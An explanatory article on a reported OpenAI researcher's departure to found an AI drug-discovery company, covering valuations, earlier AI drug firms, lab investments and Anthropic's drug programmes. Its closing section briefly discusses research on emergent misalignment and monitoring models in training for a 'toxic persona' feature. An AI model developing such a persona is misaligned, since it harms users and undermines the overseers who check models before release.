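Warp Sciences, Kevin Weil's start-up, is the closest comparison because of its links to OpenAI and Lightspeed. Weil's co-founders are DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the United States; Manohar Paluri, a former vice president at Meta's AI laboratory; and Solomon Reisberg, a drug-development specialist.

Warp sells laboratory work. A drug company that has found a promising molecule decides which variants it wants, and Warp makes and tests them. Experienced chemists lead the experiments at first, wearing cameras and gloves that record pressure and movement. Warp plans to use these recordings to teach robots the same tasks and automate the laboratory step by step. Stanciuc reports that Warp's team of about 20 had bought robotic arms and AI chips by October.

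The experiments should also improve Warp's AI models. Warp intends to record conditions and results in a standard form, including those of reactions that fail (中村, 2026, *AI創薬を支える「作って試す」仕事*). Chemists mostly publish reactions that work, so a model trained on their papers has few examples of what to avoid. A laboratory that records its failures could train its models on data that competitors can't find in the literature.

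Weil thinks this missing evidence is why AI has changed drug chemistry much less than it has changed software or mathematics. "The models need to see that data," he told Bloomberg. His company would produce the data, so he has an interest in making this argument, but it is consistent with GPT-Rosalind's low score on drug chemistry and with the more than 10,000 reactions that went into OpenAI's improvement to a single method.

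Warp's other selling point is political. American drug companies have favoured a Chinese contractor, WuXi AppTec, because it is cheaper and faster. In June the Pentagon put WuXi on a list of companies it links to the Chinese military. A judge temporarily blocked the restrictions in August. A law passed in December 2025 will limit the American government's purchases from biotechnology companies it considers a security risk, though some existing contracts have a grace period of up to five years.

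These pressures could bring Warp customers, but probably slowly, because a drug company that changes contractors has to transfer its methods and check the new laboratory's quality. If relations with China improve, Warp will have to compete mainly on speed and cost. Inc. Russia notes that Warp hasn't published any data on how well its automation works.

If the reported $2 billion is post-money, Wang's company would be worth $1.8 billion before the new money, almost three times Warp's $650 million. Part of the difference could be reasonable, because Warp doesn't own its clients' drugs and so has smaller possible profits, although it gets paid whether or not the drugs succeed. The July figure could also have been too high, which would be consistent with Wang's objection.

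### The case for the price

The best argument for a high valuation is that few researchers have trained the most advanced AI models, and the companies that employ them compete hard to keep them. Warp's pre-money valuation works out at about $33 million per team member. Mirendil's first round valued it at about $40 million per team member, if its valuation was post-money. With a team of 20, Wang's company would be valued at $90 million per person. That is high even compared with Warp and Mirendil, but it could be easier to justify if the unnamed colleagues who planned to join him are unusually senior.

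Investors are also paying for expected progress. *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Isomorphic's system correctly predicted how antibodies attach to their targets about 76% of the time on a difficult test, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. If models keep improving at this rate, a company founded in 2026 might do things that earlier AI drug companies could not.

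But rivals benefit from progress too. Buntz notes that several openly available models, including one from Chai, now roughly match AlphaFold 3 on standard tests of predicting how drug molecules attach to proteins. A lead in modelling may therefore last only a year or two unless a company has data that others lack. For a business built on old drugs, that data would probably be the unpublished results of failed trials.

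A third reason for optimism is that potential customers and buyers have plenty of money. Six drug companies have signed agreements with Chai, and OpenAI has invested in both Chai and Biossil, which has a $1 billion valuation and already owns drug candidates. An AI company might one day buy Wang's start-up to get its researchers back or to expand in biology, and could do so long before the start-up had a drug. But the investors would need a sale price of $4 billion to break even after dilution, and it is unclear whether anyone would pay that much.

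### The case against it

Wang's company has not announced any data, drug candidates or experienced drug developers. The Next Web's July article suggested that the interest in Wang had more to do with the market than with him, and funding figures support this. eWeek put the previous peak in venture funding for AI drug discovery at $1.8 billion, in 2021, while Isomorphic alone raised $7.1 billion in 2026. When investors have that much to spend, a high valuation is weaker evidence that any one company is good.

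Other start-ups have raised large sums before they had drugs, but often with more experienced leaders. Xaira Therapeutics launched in 2024 with more than $1 billion. Its chief executive, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, had been chief scientific officer of Genentech, one of the most successful biotechnology companies. An investor could reasonably trust him to recognise a bad drug candidate, but Wang's record doesn't provide comparable reassurance.

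Investors discussing a $200 million investment normally get to question the founders, meet the team and look at early results. They may know about data agreements or drug developers that haven't been disclosed. Even with this information they can be wrong, as investors in the previous generation of AI drug companies found out.

### What happened to earlier AI drug companies

Three of the best-known companies in that generation lost most of their value after listing on a stock exchange.

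| Company | Earlier price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BenevolentAI | About $2 billion as a private company in 2018; about €1.5 billion when it listed in 2022 | Lost over 90% of its value and left the stock exchange in 2025 |
| Exscientia | $22 a share when it listed in October 2021 | Recursion bought it in 2024 for about $688 million in shares |
| Recursion | $18 a share when it listed in April 2021 | Below $5 a share at the end of 2025 |

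BenevolentAI is an uncomfortable precedent because it also tried to revive old drugs and was once valued at about the price reported for Wang's company. By 2019 it was raising money at roughly half that valuation. It had licensed several stalled candidates from Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and it later tested one for daytime sleepiness in people with Parkinson's disease, but the drug never reached the market. BenevolentAI also used its knowledge graph to identify baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19, but Eli Lilly owned that drug and got the sales.

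Investors who bought Exscientia shares when the company listed did little better. The takeover price was about a quarter of what they had paid per share, and they received it in Recursion shares, which then fell further. People who had invested in either company much earlier, at lower prices, could still have made money if they sold in time. Investing in the same technology can therefore make sense at a $100 million valuation but not at $2 billion.

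These companies had weaker AI than a start-up can use today, so their record doesn't prove that Wang's company would fail. But better models would fix only some of what went wrong, because a new company's drugs would still have to work in trials. REC-994, for example, looked promising in Recursion's cell tests, but its trial did not confirm a lasting benefit.

Other deals have gone better. Fortune (2024) reports that the vaccine maker BioNTech bought InstaDeep, an AI company it had worked with on drug discovery, for $680 million. Part of that price depended on InstaDeep's later performance. Eli Lilly signed a research agreement with XtalPi worth up to $250 million, which Fortune appears to have mistaken for a purchase of the company. XtalPi went public in Hong Kong in 2024. Insilico raised about $290 million when it went public there at the end of 2025, after its drug rentosertib had shown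 promise in a Phase 2 trial.

A sale like InstaDeep's would be a very good result for founders who had raised little money, but it would disappoint investors who had paid $200 million for a tenth of Wang's company. Their share of $680 million would be $68 million. An ordinary liquidation preference would return their $200 million, but without a profit.

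## What do such departures mean for OpenAI?

OpenAI seems to have lost little so far. The only well-documented departure from its science work in 2026 is Kevin Weil's, and OpenAI was breaking up his unit when he left. Wang's departure would be a different kind of loss because he did research himself, but neither he nor OpenAI has confirmed it.

### Who has left OpenAI's science work

Weil joined OpenAI in June 2024 as chief product officer. In 2025 he started OpenAI for Science, a group meant to attract leading academics and apply the company's models to physics, biology and chemistry. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) confirms that he announced his exit on 17 April. In his post, he said OpenAI was spreading the group's work across other research teams.

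OpenAI also closed Prism, a web application for researchers that the group launched only in January. It moved Prism's team of about ten to Codex, its coding tool, according to Mint's *Srinivas Narayanan, Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026) describes a wider retreat that also ended Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

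Mint concluded that OpenAI was folding its scientific ambitions into a coding application. That was true of Prism, its general product for scientists, but in the same week OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model aimed at drug companies. In June, Buntz interviewed Joy Jiao, who led OpenAI's life sciences research, about an update to the model.

| Who | Work at OpenAI | What is known |
|---|---|---|
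| Kevin Weil | Led OpenAI for Science | Announced his exit in April and co-founded Warp Sciences |
| About ten people | Built and ran Prism | Moved to Codex, inside OpenAI |
| Miles Wang | Reinforcement learning, with research on safety and biology | Reportedly leaving in July; no public confirmation |
| Several of Wang's colleagues | Unknown | Reportedly planned to follow him; no names public |

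Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, and Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications, announced their exits on the same day as Weil, but neither worked on science. Weil doesn't seem to have taken a founding team with him, since Inc. Russia doesn't describe any of his three co-founders as coming from OpenAI.

### Why researchers leave to start companies

Wang has given no public reason for leaving. Other people's explanations show why a researcher might want to start a company, but they are not evidence of his motives.

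One common reason for leaving is control over what to work on. A large company can end a project that the people running it still believe in, as OpenAI did with Sora and Prism. In his farewell post, Peebles wrote that "cultivating entropy" was the only way for a research lab to thrive in the long term, which sounds like a plea for work outside the main plan. David Silver, who led the research behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* reports that the company is pursuing superintelligence through reinforcement learning rather than language models. Silver can put nearly all its staff and computing behind that approach.

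Weil argues that Warp's laboratory will produce experimental data that AI models lack. OpenAI researchers could also run experiments through partners such as Ginkgo and Molecule.one. But partners have their own equipment and priorities, so a founder who wants years of data in one format may prefer to own a laboratory.

Owning part of a start-up is another incentive to leave. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Ignoring dilution, OpenAI would have to be worth more than $8.5 trillion for shares bought at that price to rise tenfold, while a company that starts at $2 billion would have to reach $20 billion. A founder with 20% of a $2 billion company also has $400 million on paper. But most founders can't sell much of their stake early on, and a start-up with no product is far more likely than OpenAI to end up worthless.

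Technology companies usually grant shares that employees earn over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the shares they haven't yet earned. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. Both encourage people to stay. OpenAI is preparing for a possible stock-market listing, which would let employees sell more freely, usually after a wait of some months. Some might use the money to start companies, so a listing could bring more departures.

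### How OpenAI gains from other people's drug companies

OpenAI has invested in at least three young biology companies. It backs Chai Discovery, which had raised a total of $225 million by December 2025, according to eWeek. It also led the latest investment in Biossil. The third company is Red Queen Bio, its partner in Wang's cloning study. OpenAI led Red Queen's $15 million seed round in late 2025, and the company has now raised $36 million to design antibody drugs against dangerous pathogens, according to Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News*.

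OpenAI's stakes in these companies are tiny compared with its own $852 billion valuation. Chai was last valued at $3.8 billion and Biossil at $1 billion, so even full ownership of both would be worth less than 0.6% of OpenAI's valuation, and OpenAI owns only part of each. If a start-up grew into a $100 billion drugmaker, a 10% stake in it would be worth $10 billion, a little over 1% of OpenAI's valuation.

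Selling models to drug researchers could bring in more, and that income doesn't depend on any one drug working. OpenAI's *Rosalind* presents GPT-Rosalind as part of a workspace where scientists can connect the model to their own tools and data. Buntz lists several earlier deals, including a 2024 project with Eli Lilly on drugs against microbes and one with Sanofi and Formation Bio on software for drug development. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, became a partner in June 2026.

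In October, OpenAI also bought Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents monitor studies, track timelines and look for likely delays (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). OpenAI wants to combine these agents with Rosalind so that scientists can use its products both to make discoveries and to manage the work that follows. A company founded by former OpenAI employees could buy these products like any other customer.

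OpenAI can therefore be a company's investor, supplier and competitor at the same time. As a shareholder in Chai, it benefits if Chai's antibody-design models sell well. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 can redesign small antibodies, so a drug company might eventually use it instead of Chai's models. If Chai's programmers pay for Codex, OpenAI is also Chai's supplier.

This can work as long as Chai's specialised models are clearly better than OpenAI's general ones. Chai still has good reason to be careful about what it tells OpenAI. A shareholder often sees plans and results that a competitor would want, and a supplier can learn which features its customers need and build them itself. Contracts can restrict how OpenAI uses such information, but its staff will still know it.

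OpenAI's investments also make some of its research harder to judge. OpenAI led Red Queen Bio's seed round at about the time the two companies ran the cloning study, and both stood to gain from a good result. This doesn't suggest that the colony counts were wrong, but a repeat by an unconnected laboratory would be stronger evidence than another test by the same partners.

### Anthropic is developing drugs itself

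OpenAI has mostly sold tools and invested in other companies. Anthropic also sells tools, but has gone further into developing drugs. In April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, an AI biotechnology start-up, for about $400 million, according to a report in The Information that Mills cites. In June it launched Claude Science, a research platform, and announced its own drug programmes.

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said these programmes would cover only the early stages, before human trials, and would focus on diseases that drug companies neglect because treatments would earn too little. WTOP News' *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool, plans its own studies* (2026) also reports his practical reason for the programmes, that Anthropic needs to do this work itself to build good tools for everyone else. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug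 discovery programs to tackle diseases*, Anthropic said at the launch that Claude had gone through 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and picked out 32 candidates for computer screening. This is a quick way to choose where to start, but it provides little evidence about whether a treatment would work.

By September, Anthropic had its own biology laboratory, and its work had gone beyond computer tests, as Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports. That month, Anthropic also announced that Claude had helped discover a previously unknown enzyme system with similarities to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Some scientists thought the finding was overblown.

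Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) gives the first details of what the company is working on. Its own programmes include treatments for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, which gradually weakens the muscles. It has also worked closely with six organisations, including the large drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines.

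Anthropic has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI, perhaps to a greater degree. Finance.ua's *Anthropic планує створювати власні ліки*, relaying a report in The Verge, notes that Anthropic will sell software to drugmakers that may be its competitors. Working on neglected diseases reduces the conflict, since few customers want to sell drugs for them. Some conflict remains because a method that works for a rare muscle disease could be useful for a common one.

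John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced in mid-2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. He has not said what his role will be or whether it will involve drugs. According to Mint, he had most recently worked on AI coding tools at Google.

Anthropic may also be better at keeping its researchers. Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi wrote that Anthropic had lost relatively few research staff, while many people had left OpenAI, Google and Meta to start companies. Their article was about Mirendil, which two former Anthropic researchers founded. Anthropic's laboratory and drug programmes might help it keep biologists who would otherwise leave, but it announced both after the article appeared, so they can't explain its earlier record.

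### Do departures drain a lab or spread its methods?

A researcher who leaves takes unpublished knowledge, such as which training runs failed and why. California, where OpenAI is based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor, although departing employees still can't take confidential code or data. A group that leaves together does more damage than the same number of people leaving one by one, because the new company gets a team that already works well and the old one has to rebuild it. So it would matter if several colleagues did follow Wang.

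A more optimistic view is that former employees spread a lab's methods to fields it would never have entered, while the lab sells them models and owns part of what they build. Chai fits this view fairly well. One of its co-founders once worked at OpenAI, as The Next Web notes, and OpenAI later invested in the company.

Any profit from OpenAI's investments in two other biology companies, Biossil and Red Queen Bio, wouldn't make up for losing staff, because OpenAI could have invested in both even if no one had left. A former banker and a doctor founded Biossil, and Red Queen Bio came out of another biotechnology company, HelixNano. There is also no report that OpenAI owns part of Warp or would own part of Wang's company. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, is among Warp's individual investors, according to Stanciuc, but her personal investment gives OpenAI no stake.

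The evidence that departures have weakened OpenAI's biology work is also weak. After Weil left, the company updated GPT-Rosalind, published its study of a drug-making reaction and showed that GPT-6 models could help design proteins. Some of this work probably began before April, so any damage might not be visible until 2027. But if OpenAI's biology research had depended heavily on Weil, a slowdown would probably have started to show by now.

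A list of departures alone will overstate what a lab has lost, because labs also hire researchers from rivals and some people who leave come back. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, announced in 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion, but Fortune (2026) reports that it still struggled to keep its researchers.

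OpenAI's loss and gain from Wang's departure both look small at the moment. The names of the people who join him would be the most useful new evidence. If they included most of the researchers behind GPT-Rosalind, and the model then fell behind its rivals, that would be a serious loss. OpenAI could probably replace people who came from several unrelated teams. It also matters whose models the new company uses and whether OpenAI is a shareholder. A start-up that paid OpenAI for models and computing would return some of the value it took, but one that trained its own models or built on Anthropic's would return very little.

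### The effect on safety research

Wang's exit would probably not stop OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment. His main paper on the subject had eleven authors, one of whom has already published a follow-up, and researchers outside OpenAI have adopted the method. Wang did this work while on the reinforcement-learning team, so his exit alone would not leave a gap in the safety team.

A bigger concern is that several people with safety experience have left or may leave within a few months. Three days before the news about Wang, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. Heidecke is another of the eleven authors. Nothing public connects his exit with Wang's plans.

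David Robinson, who led the safety team's work on transparency, had quit by early October. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. He was publicly protesting how labs operate, and there is no sign that Wang shares his objections.

The merger could help the kind of research Wang did. Watching for a "toxic persona" feature is most useful while a model is still in training, and safety researchers who work alongside the training teams can do this more easily. But the same executive would be responsible for both finding problems and getting models finished, and might be less willing to delay a release.

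Outside researchers can continue much of the published work on open models, but they can't examine OpenAI's unreleased ones. If Wang and other experienced people leave, OpenAI will need to make sure someone still has the time, skill and authority to examine those models.
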